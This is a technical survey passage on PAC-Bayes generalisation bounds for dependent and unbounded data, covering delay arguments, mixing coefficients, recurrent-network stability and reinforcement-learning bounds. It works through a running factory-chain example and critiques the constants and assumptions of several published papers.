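For the factory chain, the best delay is now 34 and the bound on the gap is 0.115, compared with 0.075 if the chain's exact exponential moment is known. The assumption is the same as in the game, but the game is still useful when the user wants a complexity measure other than the KL divergence. Abélès and colleagues show that "follow the regularised leader" algorithms give such bounds, with a strongly convex function of the posterior in place of the divergence.

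In the bound of Ralaivola and colleagues, which uses blocking with β, the term 2(m − 1)β(a) is subtracted from δ, so it must be smaller than δ. The delay bound adds κ_d to the gap, so κ_d only has to be small compared with the gap. The factory chain therefore needs a spacing of 75 for blocks but only 22 or 34 for the delay.

β-mixing does cover some processes that the delay argument excludes. One is the machine that fixes the length of each run in advance. Its β(a) is at least about 0.6/a, so with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 there are at most 14 blocks, too few for a useful bound. If β shrinks at that rate, the number of blocks can grow only like √n, and the bound falls like n^(−1/4).

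Poudel's bound for an environment that switches between two regimes also uses Yu's blocks and keeps every mixing constant explicit. Its effective sample size follows from the second eigenvalue of the regime chain's transition matrix, which is 0.9 for the factory chain.

### The same game without a delay

Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024) independently developed a similar argument in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, posted a month earlier. Their player sees each observation immediately. The proof evaluates the bet from round t on the observation d steps later, which the player could hardly predict at round t. This replaces G_t(π_t) with G_{t+d}(π_t), which adds little error only if the player's distribution changes slowly.

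They therefore assume that the loss is Lipschitz in both the predictor and the observation, meaning that a change in either changes the loss by at most a proportional amount. They also assume that the sets of predictors and observations are bounded, and that π_t and π_{t+1} are close in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that exponential weights meet this last condition, since each step moves the distribution by at most η times a constant.

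Chatterjee and colleagues argue that their bound is better when the KL divergence is large, because the delay multiplies the divergence by d while their method only adds a separate term. This is true for a fixed learning rate η, but the added term is proportional to ηd, so choosing the best η brings back a factor √d next to the square root of the divergence. On the factory chain their method is clearly looser. The alarm classifiers' loss jumps when a reading crosses the threshold, so it is not Lipschitz in the ordinary distance between readings. One can formally meet the Lipschitz condition by setting the distance between any two different predictors, and between any two different observations, to 1, but the best bound on the gap is then about 0.64.

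Each group describes its own mixing assumption as the weaker one, but which is weaker depends on the theorem. For a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Chatterjee and colleagues assume φ-mixing, which implies the condition on κ_d for losses between 0 and 1, so the delay argument makes the weaker assumption. Their bound on the expected gap needs only β-mixing, which does not imply that condition. They also allow a process to start outside its stationary distribution.

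### Dependence on a graph

Some data have no time order but are still dependent. The price of a house, for example, depends on the prices of houses nearby, and this dependence fades with distance. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) combines the colouring and delay arguments for such data. Every observation sits on a node of a graph, and a player who bets on a node may use only observations at least d edges away. The term κ_d is now the largest expected gain that those distant observations allow. The d-chromatic number replaces d in the square roots. It is the number of (fractional) colours needed to keep nodes of the same colour at least d edges apart.

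When observations are nearly independent at distance d, the effective sample size is roughly the number of observations divided by d on a time line, by a factor of order d² on a two-dimensional grid, and by a factor of order d^k on a k-dimensional grid. If houses on a grid must be 10 units apart before their prices are nearly independent, 10,000 houses have an effective sample size of roughly 100.

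For a time series, the graph version has a larger dependence penalty than the original, because a graph has no direction and the player may use distant observations from the future as well as the past. If the factory machine was normal d steps ago and will be normal d steps from now, it is probably normal now. The penalty is 0.9^d/(1 + 0.9^(2d)), almost twice the original's 0.9^d/2. This paper also uses a player that needs no learning rate, with a regret term of √((3KL(ρ||μ) + 9)d/n). Its best bound for the factory is 0.34, but it halves the term for the winnings, and using that improvement in the time-series bound lowers it from 0.28 to 0.22.

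A bound that depends on the chromatic number can be very pessimistic. Suppose half of the n observations are independent and the other half all depend on each other. The chromatic number is then n/2 and the bound is trivial, even though the independent half alone would give a good one. Computing the training risk only on a large set of nodes that are far apart in the dependency graph avoids this, but it requires knowing the graph.

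### Bounded differences and reinforcement learning

Another family of proofs uses the whole log without splitting it into blocks. McDiarmid's inequality for independent data applies to any function of the sample that changes by at most c_i when observation i changes. The training risk is such a function, with c_i = c/n. Versions for dependent data multiply the sum of the squared c_i by a factor that measures the dependence. Ralaivola and colleagues use a version by Kontorovich and Ramanan to prove a bound for φ-mixing data. The factor is (1 + 2(φ(1) + φ(2) + ...))², which is 100 for the factory chain, and the limit on the gap is 0.47.

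Paulin's version for Markov chains has a smaller factor. Let t(ε) be the number of steps after which the chain's distributions from any two starting states differ by at most ε in total variation distance. The factor is

τ_min = the smallest value, over all ε from 0 up to 1, of t(ε) · ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))².

For the factory chain, the minimum occurs at six steps, where ε = 0.53, and τ_min is about 59. Catoni's bound then holds with n/59, or about 170, in place of n, and limits the gap to 0.13.

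*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin et al., 2026) applies this inequality to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. A policy is the rule that picks the actions. The data are T trajectories of H steps each. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the reward at step h is multiplied by γ^(h−1), where γ < 1 is the discount factor. The loss is minus the return, the sum of a trajectory's discounted rewards.

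Changing the reward at step h of one trajectory changes the average return by at most γ^(h−1)R_max/T. Summing the squares of these limits and applying Paulin's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ over policies,

true return ≥ observed return − R_max · √((1 − γ^(2H))/(T(1 − γ²)) · τ_min · (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(√2/δ))).

The bound has no λ because the proof applies the change of measure to the square of the gap. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning were based on the Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent a program's estimates of future reward are from one step to the next. They required a number of samples that grew like (1 − γ)^−4. For this bound the number grows only like (1 − γ)^−1, a factor that is a million times smaller when γ = 0.99.

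Zitouni and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective for Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Every 20,000 steps, their method collects 100 new trajectories of 500 steps, adjusts the posterior to improve the guaranteed return, and recomputes the guarantee with δ = 0.1. In tests on four simulated robots, the method performed about as well as the standard algorithm, and on one robot the guarantee became informative within 100,000 of the million training steps.

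With these settings and a posterior equal to the prior, the amount subtracted is 1.15 · R_max · √τ_min, and the largest possible return is about 99 · R_max. The subtraction is about 1% of the largest return for τ_min = 1 and 37% for τ_min = 1,000. The experiments used fixed values of τ_min across this range, and the guarantee was still informative at τ_min = 1,000.

These guarantees have two weaknesses. First, the formula needs τ_min as defined above, which is never below 4, but the paper also describes τ_min as the ordinary mixing time and estimates it from how fast correlations between rewards fade. The factory chain has a mixing time of 7 and a τ_min of 59, so using the mixing time would make the subtracted amount almost three times too small. Second, the returns use importance weights, which correct for evaluating the posterior's policies on data that another policy collected. A trajectory's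 weight is a product over all its steps, so changing one step rescales the whole return, but the limit γ^(h−1)R_max/T covers only the reward at that step. The limit is correct when all weights equal 1, but assuming that weighted rewards are bounded does not make it correct for other weights.

The bound also relies on restarts. Dependence exists only within a trajectory, and the subtracted amount shrinks like 1/√T. With T = 1, τ_min = 59 and a posterior equal to the prior, the subtracted amount is about 89 · R_max, close to the largest possible return. Making that single trajectory longer does not help, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible.

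## Predictors with memory and the need for stability

The alarm classifiers use only the current reading, so each observation affects a single loss. Many forecasting methods also use earlier observations. An autoregression predicts the next value from the last few. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of a hidden quantity and corrects it after every measurement, and a recurrent neural network updates a vector, its hidden state, at every step. With a filter or a recurrent network, the loss at step t depends on every earlier observation and on the predictor's initial state.

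A one-line recursion shows when this matters:

s_{t+1} = a · s_t + x_t.

Starting from s_0 instead of 0 adds a^t · s_0 to the state after t steps. With a = 0.9, an initial error of 1 shrinks to 0.005 after 50 steps, while with a = 1.1 it grows to 117. Changing one input by 1 also changes all later states. These changes add up to 10 if a = 0.9, and their sum grows without limit if a is 1 or more.

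Suppose the factory wants a forecast of the machine's next label as well as an alarm. Exponential smoothing forecasts y_t with s_t, using the recursion s_{t+1} = a · s_t + (1 − a) · y_t, and its loss is |y_t − s_t|. With a = 0 this is the label-repeating predictor, and increasing a averages over a longer past. A Kalman filter that tracks a random walk through noisy measurements takes the same form once its correction weight has settled.

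Successive forecasts share most of their inputs, so the losses would be dependent even if the labels were independent. The martingale bound still applies to the average conditional risk along the observed trajectory, even for an unstable recursion with forecasts clipped to [0, 1]. Bounding the steady-state risk also requires the recursion to be stable, so that the effect of its initial state fades.

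### Forecasts from a fixed window

Alquier and Wintenberger study forecasters that use the last p values of a bounded stationary series. The forecasters have no initial state, because the first p values serve only as inputs. If one past value changes, the forecast changes by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and each forecaster's p multiples, one for each past value, sum to at most L. The loss is the distance between the forecast and the actual value.

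In the exponential-moment step, they replace Hoeffding's inequality with an extension that Rio published in 2000. Let every observation have size at most M, let θ_∞ be an upper limit on the weak-dependence coefficients, and let h be a 1-Lipschitz function of the n observations. Then, for every λ > 0,

E[exp(λ(E[h] − h))] ≤ exp(λ²n(M + θ_∞)²/2).

The constant comes from revealing the observations one at a time. Each new observation can move h itself within a range of 2M and the expected contribution of all later observations within a range of 2θ_∞. Hoeffding's lemma for an interval of length 2(M + θ_∞) then gives a factor of exp(λ²(M + θ_∞)²/2) for each of the n steps.

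For independent labels recoded as ±1/2, M = 1/2 and θ_∞ = 0, so the exponent is λ²n/8, as in Hoeffding's inequality. For the factory labels, θ_∞ = 4.5, which makes the exponent 100 times larger, so 10,000 labels give the same bound as 100 independent ones. With the usual allowance of ln 400, the bound on the silent classifier's gap is 0.17, compared with 0.115 from the delay argument.

A forecaster uses each observation once as the value to predict and up to p times as an input. Changing one observation therefore changes the sum of the losses by at most 1 + L times as much, and Rio's inequality gives

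E[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(λ²(1 + L)²(M + θ_∞)²/(2n(1 − p/n)²)).

The label-repeating predictor has L = 1, so its limit is 0.35.

Alquier and Wintenberger use this inequality to choose among forecasting models, for example autoregressions with different p. For each model and each λ on a grid, they draw a forecaster from the Gibbs posterior. They then keep the one that minimises

−(1/λ) ln E_μ exp(−λr) + (1/λ) ln(number of candidates) + λ(1 + L)² ln³n/(n(1 − p/n)²).

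By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the first term is the minimum of r(ρ) + KL(ρ||μ)/λ over ρ. The number of candidates includes both models and values of λ. The last term should contain (M + θ_∞)²/2, but the user does not know this constant, so ln³n replaces it. Since ln³n eventually exceeds any constant, the procedure needs no estimate of the dependence.

The number of observations needed before ln³n is large enough can be very large. For the factory labels, n = 11 is enough. In the autoregression X_t = 0.9X_{t−1} + ξ_t with independent noise between −1 and 1, the values lie between −10 and 10. The general formula then gives θ_∞ ≤ 180, so ln³n is large enough only from about 250 billion observations. If the noise can reach ±1, the exact coefficient is 90, which still requires 27 million observations. Below the threshold, the theorem has an additional term for the shortfall.

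The resulting theorem is an oracle inequality, which compares the chosen forecaster with the best one available. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for n above the threshold,

R(chosen) ≤ min over models of (best risk in the model + C_1 · √(D/n) · ln^{5/2} n) + C_2 · ln(1/δ)/√n,

where D measures the model's complexity and is roughly its number of parameters, up to a logarithm. If the series is an autoregression of unknown order, the procedure therefore learns at almost the same rate as if somebody had supplied the order. But ln^{5/2} n is about 257 at n = 10,000, so the inequality says something about the rate of learning and little about the risk on a log of ordinary length.

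Their simulations show the same problem. They generated 500 observations from autoregressions of order 3 and let the procedure choose an order between 1 and 8. With the theoretical penalty it always chose order 1. They had set the penalty's constant to about 9, which matches base-10 logarithms, whereas natural logarithms give 31. After they lowered it to 0.1, a value the theorem does not cover, the forecasts were about as good as those of a standard method based on the Akaike information criterion. With normal noise the mean absolute error was 0.797 against 0.798. With skewed noise their method did better on absolute error and slightly worse on squared error, as expected of a method that minimises absolute error.

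Alquier, Li and Wintenberger (2012), in *Prediction of time series by statistical learning*, extend the argument to every loss that is a convex K-Lipschitz function of the forecast error, including the quantile losses they use to forecast French GDP. For a finite set of forecasters, they show that choosing the one with the lowest training risk is as good as using a Gibbs posterior with the best λ, so the user can choose well without knowing M and θ_∞. Computing the bound still requires both. With 20 forecasters, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, their theorem guarantees that the chosen forecaster's risk on the factory labels is within 0.73 of the best. Alquier and colleagues write that M and θ_∞ are usually unknown, and that in practice nobody can know whether the assumptions hold for a given data set. Under φ-mixing and a further condition that squared loss satisfies, they also obtain a rate of 1/n instead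 of 1/√n.

### Networks with a hidden state

A fixed window excludes Kalman filters and recurrent networks. Eringis and colleagues cover predictors of the form

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t), ŷ_t = g(s_t, x_t),

where s_t is the hidden state and ŷ_t the prediction of the label y_t. The input x_t may include past labels. The predictors must satisfy three conditions.

The main condition is uniform exponential convergence, a notion from control theory. For every bounded input sequence, there must be exactly one bounded state path defined for all past and future times. From any starting state, the distance to this path after t steps must be at most C · a^t times the initial distance, for some a < 1. The effect of changing one input on the state must also shrink like a^k after k steps, and the output function must be Lipschitz.

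For a recurrent network, f(s, x) = σ(As + Ux + b), where σ is the activation function, A and U are weight matrices and b is a vector. Two states that receive the same input move to new states whose distance is at most Lip(σ) · ‖A‖ times the old distance, where Lip(σ) is the Lipschitz constant of σ and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. All the conditions hold if

a = Lip(σ) · ‖A‖ < 1

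and the output activation is Lipschitz. The ReLU and tanh activations have Lipschitz constant 1, so ‖A‖ must be below 1, while the sigmoid has 1/4 and allows norms up to 4. The condition certainly holds if every entry of A is smaller than 1/(m · Lip(σ)) in absolute value, where m is the number of hidden units. For 128 units and ReLU this means weights below 0.008. Eringis and colleagues point out that many trained networks have small weights and that weight regularisation makes them smaller.

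The norm condition is sufficient but not necessary. The linear recursion with matrix rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.2 in one step, but both its eigenvalues are 0.5, so every state still decays. A change of coordinates turns it into a contraction, so the theorem covers it. For ReLU networks, users can look for such a change of coordinates by solving a set of matrix inequalities.

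Some useful predictors fail every version of the condition. One example is an alarm that switches on at the first fault and stays on until somebody presses a reset button. While the machine runs normally and nobody presses the button, the alarm stays in whichever state it is already in, on or off. Uniform convergence allows only one bounded path for each input sequence, so it excludes any network that stores a fact indefinitely.

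Stacking layers preserves stability but makes the estimated constants worse. If the slower of two layers has forgetting factor a, the formula of Eringis and colleagues gives √a for the pair. If every layer has forgetting factor 0.81, the bound's factor 1/(1 − a)², with a now the forgetting factor of the whole stack, rises from about 28 for one layer to 100 for two and 380 for three. Eringis and colleagues leave open whether this growth reflects a real tendency of deep networks to overfit or only the method of proof.

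### The transient and the steady state

The proof compares the training risk r(θ) with the steady-state risk R(θ) through r_∞(θ), the average loss the predictor would have on the same n steps if it had started infinitely far in the past.

Besides a, three constants describe how a recurrent network responds to its inputs: u = Lip(σ)‖U‖ for the effect of an input on the next state, v for the effect of the state on the prediction, and w for the direct effect of an input on the same step's prediction. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and let M now bound both the size of an observation and the distance between any two observations.

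The initial state comes first. After t steps, the actual state is within C · a^t · (‖s_0‖ + 2Mu/(1 − a)) of the state that the network would have had after an infinite past. Multiplying by v and K turns this into a limit on the difference in loss, and summing over t gives another factor of 1/(1 − a). Hence

|r_∞(θ) − r(θ)| ≤ (KC/n) · (2Mh + v‖s_0‖/(1 − a)), with h = uv/(1 − a)².

The steady-state part compares r_∞(θ) with its expectation R(θ). The pair (ŷ_t, y_t) is a function of the whole past, but old inputs have exponentially small effects, so the pairs are weakly dependent if the data are. Their dependence coefficient is at most θ_∞g + Mh, where

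g = uv/(1 − a) + √(1 + w²).

Rio's inequality then gives

E[exp(λ(R(θ) − r_∞(θ)))] ≤ exp(λ²K²(M(g + h) + θ_∞g)²/(2n)).

Combining the two parts gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for every ρ,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λG_1/n + G_2/n,

where G_1 and G_2 are the largest values, over all predictors in the set, of

G_1: 2K²(M(g + h) + θ_∞g)² and G_2: 2KC(2Mh + v‖s_0‖/(1 − a)).

For a fixed posterior and λ proportional to √n, the added terms shrink like 1/√n. The initial state contributes G_2/n, so it has much less effect than G_1 when the trajectory is long.

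These constants are larger than necessary. The limit on the initial state's effect holds on every trajectory, so it can enter the bound directly, without a failure probability of its own. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ, G_1 falls by a factor of four, and the best achievable limit on the steady-state part halves.

The published formula for g also mistakenly has w in place of √(1 + w²). The missing 1 accounts for the label y_t, which fluctuates whatever the network predicts. A lemma elsewhere in the paper's appendix, about the combined generator and predictor, includes this term.

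### A test with two hidden states

Eringis and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic inputs and labels generated by a small random network with two hidden states, ReLU activations, tanh outputs and bounded noise. The predictors had the same architecture, with 14 parameters including the initial state. The prior was normal with mean zero and variance 0.02 for each parameter, the posterior was the Gibbs posterior with λ = √n, and the loss was the squared error. On 10 realisations of the data, the bound was below 1 from n = 9 onwards. They chose 1 as the threshold because tanh keeps the labels between −1 and 1, so a predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of at most 1.

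The result depends on the missing 1. Without it, the published formulas give g = h = 0 for the predictor that always outputs 0, which is the centre of the prior. These values would be right if the predictor's training loss had no sampling error, but its loss is y_t², which varies with the noise. Applying Rio's inequality to this loss, with the dependence coefficient of 2 from the test, adds 36λ/n to the bound in the form that the theorem uses. With λ = √n, this term is 12 at n = 9 and falls below 1 only after about 1,300 observations. No other λ makes the bound informative at n = 9.

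The normal prior is a further problem because it gives positive probability to networks with a just below 1. The theorem needs the average over the prior of an exponential whose exponent contains 1/(1 − a)⁴, and this exponential grows so fast near a = 1 that its average is infinite. The theorem avoids this by assuming a compact set of stable predictors, but a normal prior does not satisfy that assumption unless it is truncated. The average was estimated by random sampling, which would practically never reveal the problem, because networks with ‖A‖ ≥ 1 have a prior probability below one in a billion.

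Even a correct bound just below 1 would mean little here, because the labels stay fairly close to −0.5 and a predictor that always outputs 0 has a squared error below 0.3. The test also used only one generator, whose weights the experimenters knew. Applying the formula for θ_∞ to those weights gives 1.99, which matches the value of 2 that they used, but someone with only a sensor log could not do this calculation.

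### What the theorem assumes about the data

Eringis and colleagues assume that a stable system of the same kind as the predictors generated the data from bounded, independent noise. The user need not know this system, but must know M and θ_∞. If the noise has size at most ε and the generator has constants a, u and v, their formula is

θ_∞ = 2εuv/(1 − a)².

The result is sensitive to the forgetting factor a. If the generator's a is 0.95 and the user assumes 0.9, the formula gives a quarter of the correct coefficient.

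The factory chain does not satisfy the assumption. In a stable system, noise from more than k steps ago can change the output by at most a constant times a^k. Once this bound falls below 1, old noise can no longer turn a 0 into a 1, so labels far enough apart would be exactly independent. But labels k steps apart in the factory chain have correlation 0.9^k, which is never zero. The same argument applies to every series of 0s and 1s whose dependence never ends. Eringis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary classification does not fit their framework and suggest using class probabilities as labels instead.

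The proof, however, uses the generator only to show that the data are bounded and weakly dependent. The factory labels have both properties, so the steady-state argument also works for exponential smoothing on the factory log. Each label enters one loss as the target and later losses as an input with total weight 1, so the dependence of the labels contributes 2 · 4.5 = 9. Labels from before the log contribute 1/(1 − a), and the size of the centred pair (s_t, y_t) adds 1. With the smaller constants, the limit on the gap is

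(10 + 1/(1 − a)) · √(2 ln(20/δ)/n) + 1/(n(1 − a)),

where each of 20 forecasters receives a twentieth of δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.42 for a = 0.5 and 0.69 for a = 0.9. For a = 0.99 it is 3.8, which is vacuous, although that forecaster is stable and its initial state adds only 0.01.

### Delay in place of a stable generator

Abélès and colleagues object that earlier results for dynamical systems rest on "very specific conditions" and on "unspecified problem-dependent constants that may be large". The first objection is fair, as the factory chain shows. The second is only partly right about the paper on recurrent networks. The constants in that paper are large, but it gives formulas for G_1 and G_2.

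Their alternative extends the delay method to losses that depend on the whole past, under two conditions. The first, on the predictors, is that the losses differ by at most B_d between any two input histories that agree on the last d observations. The second, on the process, is that the loss computed from only the last d observations has an expected value, given everything up to 2d steps ago, that falls below its unconditional mean by at most β_d. This β_d is a property of the loss, not the β-mixing coefficient, although for bounded losses, β-mixing with coefficients that hold uniformly over pasts implies the second condition.

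Together these conditions bound κ_d, the largest expected advantage that information at least d steps old can give. The proof has three steps:

1. Compute the steady-state loss from only the last d/2 observations, which changes it by at most B_{d/2}.
2. Replace those observations, which come from an independent copy of the process, with the real ones, given everything up to d steps ago. This costs at most β_{d/2}.
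3. Put the older observations back, at a cost of at most B_{d/2} again.

The result is κ_d = 2B_{d/2} + β_{d/2}, and the delay bounds then apply with the steady-state risk in place of the marginal risk. (The paper's formal condition has the sign of the difference reversed, but the proof establishes the correct direction.)

For exponential smoothing, the labels from d or more steps back have total weight a^(d−1), so B_d = a^(d−1). For the factory chain, β_d is at most 0.9^(d+1)/2. The table compares the single-square-root form of the delay bound with the bound from Rio's inequality. Both bounds include the effect of the initial state.

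| Forgetting factor a | Best delay d | Limit from delay | Limit from Rio's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 680 | 0.53 | 3.8 |

The delay bound is better in every row, mainly because the memory's effect on the loss cannot exceed 1 and soon becomes negligible, whereas Rio's inequality adds up the memory's worst-case effects over all later steps. Splitting the delay equally between the forecaster's memory and the chain makes the delay bound looser than necessary. For a = 0.5, allowing 10 steps for the memory and 34 for the chain lowers the limit from 0.15 to 0.13.

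The condition on B_d has its own weakness, which is that it must hold for the worst pair of histories. Suppose the factory raises an alarm whenever the smoothed value s_t is at least 1/2, and counts wrong alarms. With a = 0.9, for any d there is a sequence of recent labels that leaves s_t so close to 1/2 that the older labels determine whether the alarm sounds. Then B_d = 1 for every d and the bound is useless, even though such sequences are rare. A smooth loss avoids this problem. The approach of Eringis and colleagues also requires one, so neither method handles a hard decision based on a long memory.

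Abélès and colleagues describe their conditions as easy to verify. This is often true for B_d, because the user chose the predictors and knows their weights, but β_d depends on the unknown process, as θ_∞ does.

### Training on many independent sequences

Most generalisation bounds for recurrent networks assume that the training data consist of many independent sequences of a fixed length T, rather than a single trajectory. Eringis and colleagues list several such bounds, including a 2018 PAC-Bayes bound by Zhang, Lei and Dhillon, and note that they assume models without noise and grow with the number of time steps. Such bounds are of little use for a network that runs indefinitely. The bound of Eringis and colleagues does not grow with the running time, because the effects of old inputs on a stable network have a finite sum.

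Independent sequences remove the need for stability if the user cares only about the average loss over T steps. Suppose the company has logs from 100 identical machines, each 100 steps long, instead of one log of 10,000 steps. The average loss on each log then counts as one observation. These observations are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Catoni's bound for independent data applies with n = 100 and limits the gap to 0.17. The bound holds for every forgetting factor, including values above 1 if the forecasts stay between 0 and 1, and it requires neither a mixing condition nor a value for θ_∞.

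That risk is the expected average loss over the first 100 steps, from the same kind of start as in training. A bound on it gives no guarantee for step 10,000, where an unstable predictor may behave quite differently. Longer logs extend the guarantee to longer runs, but with the same total amount of data there are fewer independent logs. The bound is 0.55 with ten logs of 1,000 steps, and rises to a vacuous 1.7 with a single log of 10,000 steps.

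Many results on identifying linear state-space systems have a similar limitation, because they bound the error in only the first T coefficients that describe how the output responds to past inputs. Eringis and colleagues point out that predicting over an unlimited horizon requires all the coefficients, and that these bounds become infinite as T grows. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, many of these bounds also apply only to the model that a particular algorithm produces.

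## Bounded data and what can replace it

The bounds on the steady-state risk in the previous section assume that the observations or the losses stay within known limits. The factory's labels meet this assumption, but repair bills, electricity prices and signals with normally distributed noise have no largest possible value. Hoeffding's lemma and Rio's inequality do not apply to such data, and the user must instead make an assumption about how often large values occur.

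### A loss that rarely appears

An assumption of this kind is needed even for independent data. Suppose each step is a breakdown with probability 1/K, independently of the others, and the loss is K for a breakdown and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1 for every K. If K = 1,000,000, then with probability 0.99 a log of 10,000 steps contains no breakdown and has a training risk of 0.

If the breakdown probability is instead fixed at 0.0002, a log of 10,000 steps has probability 0.135 of containing no breakdown, whatever the value of K, while the risk is 0.0002K. Since K can be arbitrarily large, no finite number computed from a log of zeros is a valid 95% upper limit on the risk. A longer log does not help, because the breakdown probability can be smaller too.

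A bound on the second moment is enough to limit the risk from rare, large losses. If the loss is K with probability q and 0 otherwise, and E[ℓ²] = K²q ≤ 1, then the risk Kq is at most √q. A breakdown with at least a 5% chance of not occurring in 10,000 steps has q ≤ 0.0003, so it adds at most 0.017 to the risk.

In the PAC-Bayes proof, unbounded losses cause a problem in the exponential moment. Losses are non-negative, so R − r is at most R, and the moment for a single predictor is at most exp(λR), which is finite. But the moment can be so large that the bound is useless. For K = 1,000,000 and λ = 692, the logarithm of the moment is 691.99, so the exponential-moment term alone adds 1.00 to the bound. For a bound on r − R, a heavy upper tail can make the moment infinite. When the loss is bounded, Hoeffding's lemma keeps the moment finite and small.

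### Clipping, and four assumptions

The simplest remedy is to clip the loss by counting every loss above a level c as c. Catoni's bound then applies to the clipped risk, but a bound on the original risk must also include the part that clipping removed, E[max(ℓ − c, 0)]. Bounding this term requires an assumption about the tail of the loss.

Suppose a forecaster's errors are independent and standard normal, and the loss is the squared error, so the risk is 1. With n = 10,000, the usual allowance of ln 400 and the loss clipped at c, Catoni's bound contributes 0.0173c to the limit on the gap. At c = 6 this is 0.104, and clipping removes 0.026 of the risk, so the limit is 0.13. No other clipping level gives a smaller limit. Using the exact exponential moment of a squared normal variable instead gives 0.049, so clipping makes the limit about 2.7 times as large here.

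Assumptions weaker than boundedness cover more data but give wider bounds. One is that the variables are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are no more likely, up to constants, than for a normal variable. The sub-Gaussian norm of X is the smallest a > 0 with E[exp(X²/a²)] ≤ 2. A standard normal variable has norm 1.63. The rates in the table are for a fixed posterior.

| Assumption | What the user must know | Price of a small δ | Rate |
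|---|---|---|---|
| Loss between 0 and c, mixing data | c and a measure of dependence | ln(1/δ) | 1/√n for fast mixing, up to a logarithm |
| Bounded, weakly dependent data and a Lipschitz loss | Largest observation and θ_∞ | ln(1/δ) | 1/√n |
| Stable linear system with sub-Gaussian noise | Noise level and how strongly the system amplifies it | ln(1/δ), to the power 3/2 for squared loss | (ln n)/√n for a Lipschitz loss, (ln n)^{3/2}/√n for squared loss |
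| Slightly more than two finite moments, mixing data | The moments and a measure of dependence | 1/√δ | 1/√n |

### Squared loss and normal noise

Linear regression with normal noise is the simplest case in which the loss is unbounded but its exponential moment has a formula. If the prediction errors are independent and normal with mean zero and variance v, the risk under squared loss is v, and

ln E[exp(λ(R − r))] = λv − (n/2) ln(1 + 2λv/n) ≤ λ²v²/n.

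An earlier bound by Germain and others dropped the logarithm on the right-hand side, which left a term as large as the risk. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) keeps the logarithm, and its bound on the gap shrinks to zero as n grows if λ is proportional to √n.

This works only if the prior excludes very large weights. The risk grows with the square of the weights, so exp(λv) grows faster than a normal prior decays once λ exceeds 1/(2σ_x²σ_μ²), where σ_x² and σ_μ² are the variances of the inputs and of the prior. The average over the prior is then infinite, even though each predictor's moment is finite. For σ_x = σ_μ = 1, λ cannot exceed 1/2, so the term KL(ρ||μ)/λ is at least 2KL(ρ||μ) however long the trajectory is.

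For dependent inputs, Shalaeva and colleagues replace v inside the logarithm with a smaller number based on the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. Their bound then decreases with n, but not to zero. Suppose a single input has variance 1 and correlation 0.9^k over k steps, and let Δ be the distance between a predictor's weight and the true one. The risk is Δ² plus the noise variance, and the bound always exceeds the training risk by at least 0.947 times the prior average of Δ². The training risk converges to the true risk, so this gap comes only from the proof.

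Using all the eigenvalues removes it. If the prediction errors are jointly normal and their covariance matrix has eigenvalues e_1, ..., e_n, then R is the average of the eigenvalues and

ln E[exp(λ(R − r))] = λR − ½ Σ ln(1 + 2λe_i/n) ≤ (λ²/n²) Σ e_i² ≤ λ²S/n,

where S is the sum of the squared covariances between errors k steps apart, over all positive and negative k. This again gives a rate of 1/√n. Suppose there are 20 candidate weights, Δ² is at most 1 and averages 1/2 under the prior, and the noise variance is 1. The remainder in the published bound is 0.47 however long the series is. The bound with all eigenvalues adds at most 0.17 at n = 10,000.

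The published proof also assumes that the noise is independent of all the inputs. This fails in an autoregression, one of the paper's main applications, because today's noise becomes part of tomorrow's input. With coefficient 0.9 and unit noise variance, the errors of a predictor that always outputs 0 have a covariance matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is near 0.28 on a long series, while the formula in the proof gives 1.22. The calculation with all eigenvalues avoids this problem because it uses the covariances of the errors.

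In 2021 Eringis, Leth and others extended this line of work to linear systems with a hidden state and no inputs, but their bound does not shrink to zero either.

### Bounds that use only second moments

A KL bound needs the exponential moment, which involves all moments of the training risk. Alquier and Guedj (2018), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, avoid this by measuring the distance between posterior and prior differently. In its simplest form, the argument writes the posterior average as a prior average and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

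E_ρ|R − r| = E_μ[(ρ/μ)|R − r|] ≤ D(ρ,μ) · √(E_μ(R − r)²), with D(ρ,μ) = √(E_μ[(ρ/μ)²]).

Markov's inequality, applied to the last factor, completes the proof as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

|R(ρ) − r(ρ)| ≤ D(ρ,μ) · √(V/δ),

where V is the prior average of the variance of the training risk. The square of D minus 1 is the chi-square divergence. *Pseudo-Bayesian Learning with Kernel Fourier Transform as Prior* (2018) uses the theorem in this form for dependent samples.

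Dependence affects the generalisation bound only through V. Davydov's covariance inequality bounds the covariance between losses k steps apart by a constant times α(k)^{1/r} · (E[ℓ^s])^{2/s}, where 1/r + 2/s = 1 and α(k) is the strong-mixing coefficient. If these terms have a finite sum over k, V is of order 1/n and the generalisation bound is of order 1/√n. With r = s = 3, squared loss requires the data to have a finite sixth moment. If the loss has infinite variance, Hölder's inequality can replace Cauchy–Schwarz. For independent losses with a finite moment of order 1.5, the rate is then n^(−1/3).

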